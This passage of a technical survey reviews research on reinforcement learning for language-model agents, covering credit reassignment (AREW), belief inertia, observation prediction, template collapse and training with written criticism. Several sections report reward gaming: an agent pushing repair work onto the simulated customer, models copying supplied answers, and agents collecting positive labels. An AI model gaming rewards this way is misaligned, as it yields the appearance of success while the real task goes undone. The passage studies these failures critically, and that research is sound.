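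$$A'_t = A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} 1/P & \text{for a step labelled } +1 \\ -1/N & \text{for a step labelled } -1 \\ 0 & \text{for a step labelled } 0. \end{cases}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In an example with $\lambda = 0.3$, a four-question interview ends in a wrong diagnosis, every question has an advantage of −0.2, and only the first question is useful. The calculation is as follows.

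| Question | Label | Original advantage | Adjustment | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What medicines do you take? | +1 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| One the patient can't answer | −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| The medicines question again | −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Another the patient can't answer | −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Because the diagnosis was wrong, ordinary RL would have discouraged the useful question along with the others. AREW still reinforces it. Its adjustments add up to zero, so they shift credit between steps without changing the total.

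However, AREW adjusts credit only if the conversation contains both positive and negative labels. If every question is useless, it has nothing to shift credit towards. A completely locked agent would therefore get no help from the labels on its questions, much as GRPO gets no signal from a group of equally bad answers.

The labels don't have to be perfect. Zou and colleagues show that, to first order, the extra improvement in action selection is proportional to $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the weighted share of correct labels, so AREW helps if $a$ is above one half and does harm if it is below. A step has more weight when the choice of question has more effect on what an ideal reasoner would learn and when the update can more easily change the agent's choice. For example, if three minor questions, each with a weight of 1, have correct labels and a crucial one with a weight of 4 has a wrong label,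 $a$ is 3/7, and AREW makes the agent's questions worse even though most of the labels are correct.

### Results of AREW

Zou and colleagues compared AREW with ordinary PPO on seven tasks from three areas. Besides MediQ, they used technical troubleshooting and a task in which the agent works out a user's taste in films. In the film task, the agent chooses two films and a few attributes, and the user says which film they prefer on those attributes. If one film is better on every chosen attribute, the agent learns nothing about the user's taste from the answer.

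The table gives test scores for selected tasks, with labels on both questions and updates.

| Model and task | Before RL | Ordinary PPO | PPO with AREW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, film preferences, three attributes | 10.00 | 18.33 | 80.33 |
| Qwen, MediQ | 39.00 | 50.50 | 61.25 |
| Qwen, hard troubleshooting | 13.33 | 21.33 | 42.33 |
| Llama, film preferences, three attributes | 12.33 | 11.00 | 77.67 |
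| Llama, MediQ | 35.25 | 63.50 | 70.75 |

AREW outperformed PPO in all 28 combinations of task, model and label type, though in one case by only 0.4 points. Labeling both questions and updates worked better than labeling questions alone in 11 of 14 cases.

Behaviour changed most clearly in the film task. After ordinary PPO, about 5 per cent of Qwen's comparisons were informative by the researchers' rule, compared with 83 per cent after AREW. This rule is almost the same as the one used to label the training steps, so the researchers also had GPT-5 rate the questions. The GPT-5 rating rose from 0.177 to 0.669.

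On MediQ, the choice of measure matters more. The researchers' own measure of question quality rose from 0.222 to 0.539, but GPT-5's rating of question quality rose only from 0.275 to 0.335. Its rating of updating rose much more, from 0.355 to 0.666. So AREW may have improved Qwen's use of the patient's replies more than it improved Qwen's questions.

However, Zou and colleagues didn't repeat the "Unknown" test after AREW. That test would show directly whether the final diagnosis now depended more on the interview.

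They also don't describe any run that starts from a model already locked by ordinary RL, so their results are evidence of prevention, not repair. On the film task, Qwen and Llama scored poorly before RL as well, so AREW mostly taught them a skill they had never had. An experiment on repair would apply AREW to the unresponsive MediQ checkpoint.

### Wrong labels and rewarded labels

To test how much label quality matters, Zou and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random and trained Qwen again.

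| Share of labels flipped | Film preferences, three attributes | Hard troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary PPO | 18.3 | 21.3 |

The decline on the film task is very uneven, although they describe it as gradual. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels halved the score, while flipping 20 per cent lowered it much less. With half the labels flipped, the labels carry no information and the formula predicts no benefit, yet the score was 12 points above ordinary PPO. Chance differences between training runs probably explain much of this. The gain of 62 points with correct labels is too large to explain that way, but smaller differences on this task are hard to interpret without repeated runs.

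Adding the labels to the reward is more obvious and, with correct labels, worked nearly as well on the film task, scoring 73.67. But rewarding every positive label encourages the agent to collect them. AREW divides a fixed amount of credit among the positive steps, so an agent can't increase the total by producing more of them. When the researchers turned 30 per cent of the negative labels positive, the ratio of positive to negative text reached 5.94 with added rewards, compared with 1.58 with AREW.

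### A customer who does the agent's work

Zou and colleagues also tested AREW on τ²-bench-Telecom, a benchmark in which an agent solves customers' phone problems. The agent can use the company's tools, and the customer, played by GPT-4o, can check and repair the phone.

When trained with ordinary PPO, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This worked on some tasks, so it earned rewards early on, but the model failed when it had to make the repair itself. When trained with AREW, the model kept using its tools, and its average reward after 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 under ordinary PPO.

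The agent had settled on the easiest source of reward and practised the alternative less and less. This resembles self-locking, but the test doesn't show that the agent was ignoring evidence. To produce the labels, developers would also have to write a list of expected actions for each new kind of problem. In a version of the test without a customer, negative labels came from failed or repeated tool calls, but positive ones came from the benchmark's own list of expected actions.

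### Observations that don't change an agent's belief

Belief tracking can fail even when the evidence is plain. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a table, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere.

The researchers collected 100 such cases from agents trained with SFT or RL. They then traced each agent's belief by inserting a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box, at different points in its history. Before the model writes a word, it gives each possible next word a score called a logit, with higher scores meaning higher probability. If $\ell(h)$ is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" after history $h$, the measured belief is

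$$\ell(h) - \ell(\text{no history}).$$

The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that question. The researchers reversed the sign when the right answer was "no", so a positive value always meant a correct belief.

Before the agent acted, its belief was close to zero. After it acted, but before it saw the result, it strongly expected the wrong outcome. Seeing the result moved its belief slightly in the right direction, but on average the belief stayed wrong. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they cut the history to the last two turns, the inertia persisted in 95 per cent of the cases, so the agent had not simply lost the observation in a long text.

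They then added a description of the true state of the home to the agent's history. The measured belief became correct, and both kinds of agent succeeded much more often on these cases. But some of the improvement could have come from facts in the description that the agent had not yet seen. A fairer test would repeat only the observation that the agent had ignored.

Correcting the belief in this way requires someone who already knows the true state. Wang, Leong and colleagues therefore propose a method called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), which an agent can use on its own. At each step, the agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with what did happen, and writes a new summary of the situation. It then uses the summary to choose its next action.

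The paper describes the agent as writing its expectation before seeing the result, but the formulas and prompts already include the result. The agent is therefore stating what it would have expected rather than making a true prediction. This may still make a contradiction easier to notice.

The table gives success rates in per cent on tasks unlike those used in training. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the agent reasons before each action.

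| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct | The same with EVU | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | The same with EVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 47.6 | 49.8 | 70.8 | 79.1 |
| VirtualHome | 12.8 | 13.6 | 24.8 | 36.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 57.8 | 60.9 | 52.8 | 70.8 |

Across all the experiments, EVU added an average of only 3.28 points as a prompt, but 10.37 points when it was part of training. It also gave the agents correct beliefs on the 100 cases of neglect, and the improvement was largest when they wrote the new summary. This is direct evidence of greater responsiveness, because the probe measured belief after a particular observation.

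Longer reasoning doesn't explain EVU's gain. In a test with DeepSeek on ALFWorld, EVU had a success rate of 49.8 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent when the agent was prompted to reflect several times, and EVU used fewer reasoning tokens. The trained version of EVU builds the routine into the agent's training from the start, and the researchers don't report using it to retrain the agents that had shown belief inertia.

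### Training agents to predict what they will see

An agent that can predict the result of a command should more easily recognise when the actual result is surprising. Ordinary SFT doesn't train agents to make these predictions. The training examples include the environment's responses, but the loss usually counts only the agent's actions.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, included the responses in the loss too. Their method, ActObs, minimises

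$$-\frac{\sum_{\text{actions}}\log p + \lambda\sum_{\text{observations}}\log p}{N_a+\lambda N_o},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token, and $N_a$ and $N_o$ are the numbers of action and observation tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary SFT, and ActObs sets it to 1. The agent still writes only actions when in use.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 recordings of an agent working at the command line. They then gave every model the same GRPO training, without further observation loss. The table shows the final results, in per cent, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) and aider-polyglot (225 code-editing tasks).

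| Model and SFT method | Terminal-Bench Pass@1 | Terminal-Bench Pass@16 | aider-polyglot Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, actions only | 5.6 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| 4B, ActObs | 7.2 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| 8B, actions only | 12.3 | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| 8B, ActObs | 11.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 |

ActObs's advantage appeared only after RL. After SFT, the two 4-billion-parameter models scored 4.4 and 4.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench, and ActObs was slightly worse on code editing. As in Aphale and Liu's experiments, scores after SFT poorly predicted how much a model would gain from RL. The clearest gain was in code editing for the smaller model. Its lead of 1.1 points on Terminal-Bench at Pass@16 is within the margin of error, and the larger model became slightly worse at solving tasks on the first attempt.

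SFT on actions alone also made the models worse at predicting terminal output. ActObs prevented this loss and kept the agent's commands more varied during RL. When Zhang and colleagues raised the ordinary model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the ActObs model's, its scores changed by at most 0.7 points, so greater randomness alone doesn't explain the benefit of ActObs.

Including the inputs in the SFT loss made Sorensen and colleagues' models slightly worse, but those inputs were mostly survey questions that didn't depend on earlier answers. A command's output does depend on the command, so learning to predict it teaches the model about the effects of its own actions.

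Agents can also learn to predict observations during RL. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two tasks to each update, using the agent's own recent attempts. In state prediction, the model predicts the next observation from a situation and an action. In inverse dynamics, it infers the action that came between two successive observations. If a drawer is closed and then open, for example, the action was to open it. The weight on both tasks falls to zero by the end of training, so that the model is then trained on the reward alone.

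With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised GRPO's success rate from 72.8 to 77.4 per cent on ALFWorld and from 56.8 to 67.0 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, at 2.8 and 2.5 points. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied by roughly 2 to 5 points, so only the small model's WebShop gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. When Wang, Li and colleagues kept the weight constant, the small model's WebShop gain fell from 10.2 to 6.0 points.

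Results from command-line tasks are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested ECHO, an existing method that adds observation prediction to RL at a constant weight. Starting from ordinary SFT, ECHO raised the smaller model's Pass@1 on Terminal-Bench from 5.6 to 5.9 per cent but lowered the larger model's from 12.3 to 9.6 per cent. The different tasks or the constant weight could explain why ECHO helped less than EnvRL.

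These gains in success don't show that the agents made better use of what they observed. A model that accurately predicts the result of a command might choose better commands from the start and need to correct itself less. Replacing the terminal output with uninformative text, as in the MediQ test, would show how much the later commands depended on the real output.

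## Agents whose reasoning no longer depends on the task

Another way to test whether an agent uses what it reads is to check whether its written reasoning changes with the task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that RL can leave agents with reasoning that varies between attempts but would fit any task about equally well, which they call template collapse. A plain-language summary of *RAGEN-2* compares such an agent to a student who memorises one essay with blanks in it and uses it for every question.

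### The echo trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, described a more obvious form of the failure. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with RL on several games. In one, the model chooses between two slot-machine arms called Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always pays 0.15, while Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so Dragon is better on average. Before training, the model speculated about what the names meant and came to varying conclusions. After 150 updates, it wrote sentences such as "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" without giving a reason.

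Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. RL reinforces wording that happened to come before a reward, the model produces more of that wording, and the next update reinforces it again. Choosing Dragon is not a mistake, but the reward often eventually collapsed in training on this game and on two grid puzzles.

A drop in the spread of rewards gave early warning. In one run on FrozenLake, where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at update 40, but the average reward didn't fall until about update 90. Once the gradients began to spike, recovery became unlikely.

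This kind of repetition lowers the entropy of the model's text, so a developer who monitors entropy may notice it, but template collapse can leave entropy high.

### Variation within a task and dependence on the task

Let $X$ be everything the model has read when it starts to reason, and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. The total variation in the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = H(Z\mid X) + I(X;Z).$$

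The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variation among attempts at the same task, which is what developers usually monitor. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the extent to which the reasoning depends on the task. It equals the average of

$$\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)},$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of the reasoning trace $z$ in the task that produced it and $p(z)$ is its average probability over all tasks. If every trace is equally likely in every task, the ratio is always one and the mutual information is zero.

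Suppose two puzzles are equally common. In the first, a box must go left, and in the second, it must go up. A collapsed model has four stock traces, such as "I will study the grid and plan each move carefully", and uses each a quarter of the time in both puzzles. A second model has two traces about going left, which it uses only in the first puzzle, and two about going up, which it uses only in the second. The results below use base-2 logarithms.

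| Model | Entropy within a task | Mutual information | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four interchangeable traces | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two traces for each puzzle | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The total is the same for both models, but entropy, the usual measure, is higher for the collapsed one, so anyone who monitored only entropy would choose the wrong model.

### Matching a trace to its task

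Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, because there are too many possible traces. Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test, which asks which task produced a given trace. With 64 tasks, it works like this:

1. Collect several reasoning traces from the model for each task.
2. Put one of these traces after each of the 64 prompts in turn, and calculate how probable the model finds that exact text each time.
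3. Choose the task that makes the trace most probable.
4. Repeat this for all the traces and count how often the chosen task is the right one.

If the traces are interchangeable, the test does no better than chance, which is 1 in 64, or 1.56 per cent. In the two-puzzle example, it would identify the right puzzle half the time for the collapsed model and every time for the other. The main training runs sampled only eight tasks per update, and chance with eight tasks is 12.5 per cent.

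A related measure uses the probabilities themselves rather than only the top choice. It takes the logarithm of a trace's probability under its own task and subtracts the logarithm of the trace's average probability across all the tasks. Both measures use attempts that RL has already collected, and neither needs a second model.

A high score doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because a trace that copies out the puzzle's layout and then follows a stock plan is easy to match to its task. The test also covers only the written reasoning, and an agent may still choose suitable actions after generic reasoning. In the first RAGEN paper, models trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, solved 21.5 per cent of puzzles with written reasoning and 20.7 per cent without it.

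When Wang, Gui and colleagues trained agents by ordinary RL, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best of their mutual-information measures had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information therefore tracks task success better than entropy does, but the correlation is still modest.

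### Weak rewards and steady regularisation

Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse to a low signal-to-noise ratio in the RL updates. Each update combines a gradient from the reward with gradients from regularisation, which here means the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over more tokens. They prove that the reward gradient for a task $x$ can be no larger than

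$$\|g_{\text{reward}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards among attempts at the task. The constant $C$ reflects how strongly the probabilities of those attempts respond to a change in the weights. Equal rewards produce no reward gradient at all, as in the groups without signal in GRPO, and the inequality extends this to rewards that differ only slightly.

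For example, suppose $C$ is 3 and the regularisation gradient has size 1. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the reward gradient can be as large as 6, so regularisation may account for only a seventh of the combined size. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the reward gradient is at most 0.6, so regularisation accounts for at least 62.5 per cent.

The measured gradients mostly fit this account. When Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance, the reward gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation gradient was about the same in every group. They also trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban. At every update, they ranked the tasks by reward variance and trained each copy on a different quarter. The copy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1 per cent of puzzles and scored 0.95 on mutual information, while the copy trained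 on the lowest-variance quarter solved 11.0 per cent and scored 0.73.

These runs show that low reward variance harms both success and dependence on the task, but they do not show that regularisation is the reason. The KL penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, where its reasoning did depend on the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that a model keeps nearly the same mutual information if it stays close enough to its starting point. In one set of their charts, runs with KL or entropy regularisation as the intervention kept their mutual information while the baseline lost it.

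The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause than the KL penalty, because it rewards variation within a task even when that variation is unrelated to the task. Chance differences in reward could also be responsible. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a chance difference of 0.01 can change the weights as much as a real difference of 1. Training on low-variance tasks without the entropy bonus or the KL penalty would help separate these explanations. If reasoning still became generic, regularisation could not be the main cause.

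### Training only on tasks with varied rewards

The proposed remedy, SNR-Aware Filtering, leaves out tasks whose attempts all earn similar rewards. At each update, the model makes 16 attempts at each of eight tasks. The training program ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps them in order, starting with the highest, until they account for 90 per cent of the total variance. If the variances are 4, 3, 2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 10, so the program keeps the first three tasks. In one Sokoban comparison, the filter kept an average of 3.2 of the eight tasks.

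This method discards groups without signal, whereas He and colleagues added invented rewards to them. The first RAGEN paper had already tested a simpler filter that kept a fixed share of tasks. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the more variable half of the tasks prevented the reward from collapsing.

Wang, Gui and colleagues tested the new filter on Sokoban, FrozenLake, MetaMathQA mathematics questions, and Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the highest success rate (%) in each run, without and with the filter.

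| Model and RL method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 |

Across all models, methods and tasks, the success rate rose in 30 of 40 comparisons and fell in eight, mostly by less than a point. The largest gains were on FrozenLake with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that also accepts images. Its success rate rose from 16.0 to 69.5 per cent with the grid as text and from 19.5 to 79.0 per cent with the grid as an image.

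The size of the gain is uncertain. Wang, Gui and colleagues report the comparison for Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on Sokoban several times, sometimes with a different number of attempts per task, and the filter's advantage ranges from about 3 to 20 percentage points. The advantage is positive each time, so the benefit on Sokoban is probably real, but differences of a point or two elsewhere may be due to chance.

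### Mutual information after filtering

Another set of Sokoban runs with Qwen2.5-3B compared rules for choosing the tasks. Success is again the highest rate reached in the run, and the other two measures come from that point in training.

| Tasks used in each update | Success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Those with 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
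| The half with the highest reward variance | 44% | 89% | 1.47 |
| The half with the lowest reward variance | 29% | 47% | 5.31 |
| Those with at least a fifth of the largest variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
| Chosen by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The standard filter raised retrieval accuracy from 54 to 84 per cent while entropy fell. The reasoning became more closely tied to the task and less varied within it. Even without the filter, accuracy was far above chance, so the traces were not yet interchangeable when success peaked.

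The last two rows show that higher retrieval accuracy doesn't always mean greater success. The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and the least successful run had the highest. In a separate test, the researchers kept every task but used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent, although the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A rise in mutual information therefore doesn't prove that an agent has improved.

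The fourth row also fits the proposed explanation poorly. If the explanation were right, training on the lowest-variance half of the tasks should have produced a lower success rate than training on all of them, but the rate was 12 points higher.

### When the filter fails

The filter works only when some tasks have much more varied rewards than others. On FrozenLake with GRPO, it lowered success by 3 points in the main comparison and by 5 in another setup. In the second case, the standard deviation of reward variance across tasks was only 0.33 times the mean, compared with 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban setups where the filter helped. When reward variance is similar across tasks, the filter discards useful data almost at random. Wang, Gui and colleagues suggest that developers calculate this ratio before training, although three setups are too few to establish a threshold.

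Random events also make the filter less useful. When the researchers increased the chance that a FrozenLake agent would slip in an unintended direction, the filter kept a clear advantage up to 50 per cent randomness but lost it at 80 to 100 per cent. On very slippery ice, attempts succeed or fail mostly by luck, so high reward variance no longer identifies tasks the agent can learn from.

All these runs used the filter during the original RL, so they test whether it prevents collapse. Repairing a collapsed agent could be harder, because the agent may earn nearly the same reward on every attempt at every task. The filter would then have no informative tasks to select, and it can't create new kinds of attempt.

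### Why more diversity may not help

Adding four more stock traces to the collapsed model in the two-puzzle example would raise its entropy from 2 to 3 bits and leave its mutual information at zero. More generally, an intervention increases dependence on the task only if it increases total variation by more than variation within each task. In the Sokoban runs, training on the low-variance half produced by far the highest entropy in the table and lower retrieval accuracy than training without a filter.

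Two remedies that aim at output diversity, annotation-anchored training and REDIPO, increased the variety of answers to the same prompt, which corresponds to $H(Z \mid X)$. Their evaluations also measured quality, so answers unrelated to the prompt would probably have scored badly. But an agent's reasoning often has no such check, because the reward depends only on the outcome.

An agent's reasoning can depend on the task without responding to feedback. An agent could pass the retrieval test by writing reasoning that clearly belongs to one Sokoban puzzle, yet ignore the message that its last push failed. To measure responsiveness to feedback more directly, researchers could vary the test by using two histories with the same puzzle and attempted push, one ending with a report that the box moved and the other with a report that it didn't. They could then check whether the agent's next piece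 of reasoning can be matched to the report it received.

Even a perfect score on that test would show only that the feedback changed the reasoning, so the researchers would also have to check whether the next move was better. The chemistry model that Aneesh and colleagues trained, for example, might do well on the test even though its revisions did more harm than good.

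## Training with written criticism in the prompt

A reward or a request to try again can indicate that a model failed, but not why. Written criticism can also identify the faulty step and suggest a fix. Several groups have recently trained models with such criticism in the prompt, and one also tested the effect of false criticism.

### What a score leaves out

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two comments, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling a response compact but full of typos. A scoring system might convert both comments to a score of 0.8. A model trained only on that score can't learn whether to shorten its answer or correct its spelling.

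A reward that only marks answers right or wrong carries even less information. It provides at most one bit per attempt, and that only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 2 per cent, the average is about 0.14 bits. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of attempts needed to estimate a useful update can grow in inverse proportion to the success rate. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time would then need about ten times as many attempts as one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

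Putting more information in the prompt can help a model without any training. *LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was more accurate on AIME 2024 when it was given either its own wrong attempts, which it had to correct, or worked examples of other mathematics problems. But the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that such help usually lasts for only one episode.

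### Why models learned to ignore worked solutions

Similar help no longer improved results when Li, Wang and colleagues put it into the RL prompts. They first gave the model the correct answer to each problem. Its accuracy on the training problems rose sharply, but because it could earn the reward by copying the answer, its test accuracy was no better than after ordinary GRPO.

They then gave it correct solutions to other problems, chosen at random or for their similarity. The model often ignored these solutions and answered directly, a pattern they call behaviour collapse. They attribute this to direct answers being simpler and earning the same reward.

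RL reinforces the use of a worked solution only if using it leads to more correct answers. Suppose a loosely related solution raises the success rate from 60 to 62 per cent. The success rate in a group of eight attempts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so a 2-point gain is hard to detect. Training would then do little to favour attempts that use the solution over attempts that skip it.

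### Abstracted lessons and an instruction to analyse them

Li, Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, LANPO, that makes the retrieved material more useful and requires the model to discuss it. The training program keeps a pool of summaries from earlier attempts and, for each new problem, selects only those from sufficiently similar problems. Each summary states general principles and common mistakes rather than the full solution. The prompt includes instructions to analyse these lessons first, then write a plan and solve the problem.

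In a second form of LANPO, the model reviews its own earlier attempt at the same problem without being told whether it was right, so it can't copy a known answer. Before RL, a short SFT stage teaches the model to write summaries, apply lessons from other problems and review its own work. During RL, some prompts contain only the question, so the model also practises solving problems unaided.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of mathematics problems. Both models started RL from a pretrained Qwen model that had gone through SFT.

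| Training | Test prompt | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Question only | 42.8 | 62.3 |
| LANPO with lessons | Question only | 44.7 | 64.9 |
| LANPO with lessons | Question and lessons | 47.4 | 63.9 |
| LANPO with self-review | Question only | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| LANPO with self-review | Question and earlier attempt | 45.8 | 67.8 |

Both forms improved scores by about 1.5 to 2.6 points when the prompt contained only the question. The evidence that the models used the lessons well at test time is weaker. Adding lessons to the test prompt lowered the larger model's average by 1 point. It raised the smaller model's average by 2.7 points, but almost all of this gain came from one set of problems, AMC, where the model's score rose from 60.5 to 72.2 per cent.

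Reviewing an earlier attempt helped both models. However, the GRPO models in this comparison received only the question, so the table can't show whether LANPO made its models better at self-review or whether self-review would have helped any model.

### Producing the answer that a comment describes

Luo and colleagues use criticism as a description of the answer that the model should produce. For each prompt $x$, the starting model writes a response $y$, and a reviewer writes a comment $c$ about it. The model then trains on the same response with the comment placed before the prompt. The objective is to maximise

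$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x, c)].$$

The resulting model is called a feedback-conditional policy. At inference, a user asks for a good answer by supplying the comment that such an answer would receive.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function, flatten, that turns its input into a flat list of integers. The starting model might write a long version that works, which the reviewer calls correct but inefficient, or a short version with a bug, which the reviewer calls compact but wrong. Versions that are both correct and short may be rare in the training data. Since the model already understands the words in both comments, it may be able to combine them when a user asks for code that is "functionally correct, efficient, and compact".

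The ideal result follows from Bayes' rule. If $P(c \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the reviewer makes comment $c$ about response $y$, then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y')}.$$

The following table applies this formula to invented figures for the flatten task.

| Version of the function | Starting probability | Chance of the comment "correct and compact" | Probability when the prompt contains that comment |
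|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 60% | 2% | 36% |
| Short but faulty | 38% | 1% | 11% |
| Correct and short | 2% | 90% | 53% |

The rare good answer becomes the most likely one, even though nobody gave it a score. The formula has the same form as the optimum of KL-regularised RL, with the logarithm of $P(c \mid x,y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. In theory, the method therefore doesn't change the relative probability of two answers that are equally likely to receive the comment.

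After this first stage, the model writes new answers with a positive comment in the prompt, and the reviewer comments on them. Suppose the model tries to write a correct and compact function but produces one that fails on an empty list. The next round of training pairs that function with the reviewer's complaint about empty lists, so the failed attempt becomes a valid example of what the complaint describes. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments this method matched or surpassed GRPO and training on selected good answers, without converting comments to scores.

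This kind of sensitivity to a comment differs from responding to a correction, because the prompt contains no earlier answer to revise and the comment describes the answer still to come. In this format, the comment "this code is too slow" would be an instruction to write slow code, whereas a user complaining about a previous answer would want faster code. Special markers around the comment could distinguish the two uses, but a model would still need other training to revise its work after a complaint.

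### Learning first answers from later revisions

Song and colleagues train models on revisions made after criticism, to improve answers to users who give no feedback. They first tried ordinary RL on two-turn conversations, rewarding both the first answer and the revision. This improved the revisions but usually did little for the first answers. As in "try again" training, rewarding revisions does not necessarily improve the model's first answer.

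Their first remedy is self-distillation. The model gives a first answer $y_1$ to question $x$, receives a comment $c$, and writes a revision $y_2$. Training then changes the probability of the revision as a response to the original question, with neither the first answer nor the comment in the prompt. The gradient of the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_2)-\bar R_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big],$$

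where $R(y_2)$ is the revision's reward and $\bar R_1$ is the average reward of the first answers. If one first answer in eight is right and all eight revisions are right, each revision has an advantage of 0.875. GRPO would usually subtract the average reward of the revisions instead, which is 1, leaving no signal even though the criticism had worked perfectly.

One of the tasks, Knights and Knaves, is a logic puzzle about people who either always tell the truth (knights) or always lie (knaves). Suppose Ann says that she and Ben are both knaves, and the model answers that they are. The comment might point out that Ann's statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. The model revises its answer to say that Ann is a knave and Ben is a knight. Self-distillation makes this revised answer more probable when the model is given only the puzzle.

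The second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the criticism. It maximises

$$J - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log \pi(c_t\mid x_t,y_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over the conversation, $c_t$ is the comment on answer $y_t$ in turn $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. In the puzzle, the model would learn to write the objection to its first answer. This resembles ActObs, which trains agents to predict the output of their commands. Even if every attempt fails and earns the same reward, the words of the criticism still provide a training signal.

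Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on comments written by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct, without any feedback at test time.

| Task | Single-turn RL | Two-turn RL | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix, a grid puzzle | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
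| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

The MATH-500 figures come from models trained on DeepMath, a separate set of problems. The gains were much larger on the puzzles, where training and test problems were more alike. Ordinary two-turn RL raised first-answer accuracy on Binary Matrix from 12.5 to 95.0 per cent, an exception to the claim that it does little for first answers.

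### Better answers and better corrections

These results show that the models learned from criticism during training, but not that they became easier to correct. Suppose a model initially answers 40 per cent of questions correctly and corrects half its errors after criticism, reaching 70 per cent. After training, it answers 80 per cent correctly and corrects a quarter of its errors, reaching 85 per cent. The trained model is more accurate both before and after criticism, but half as likely to correct an error.

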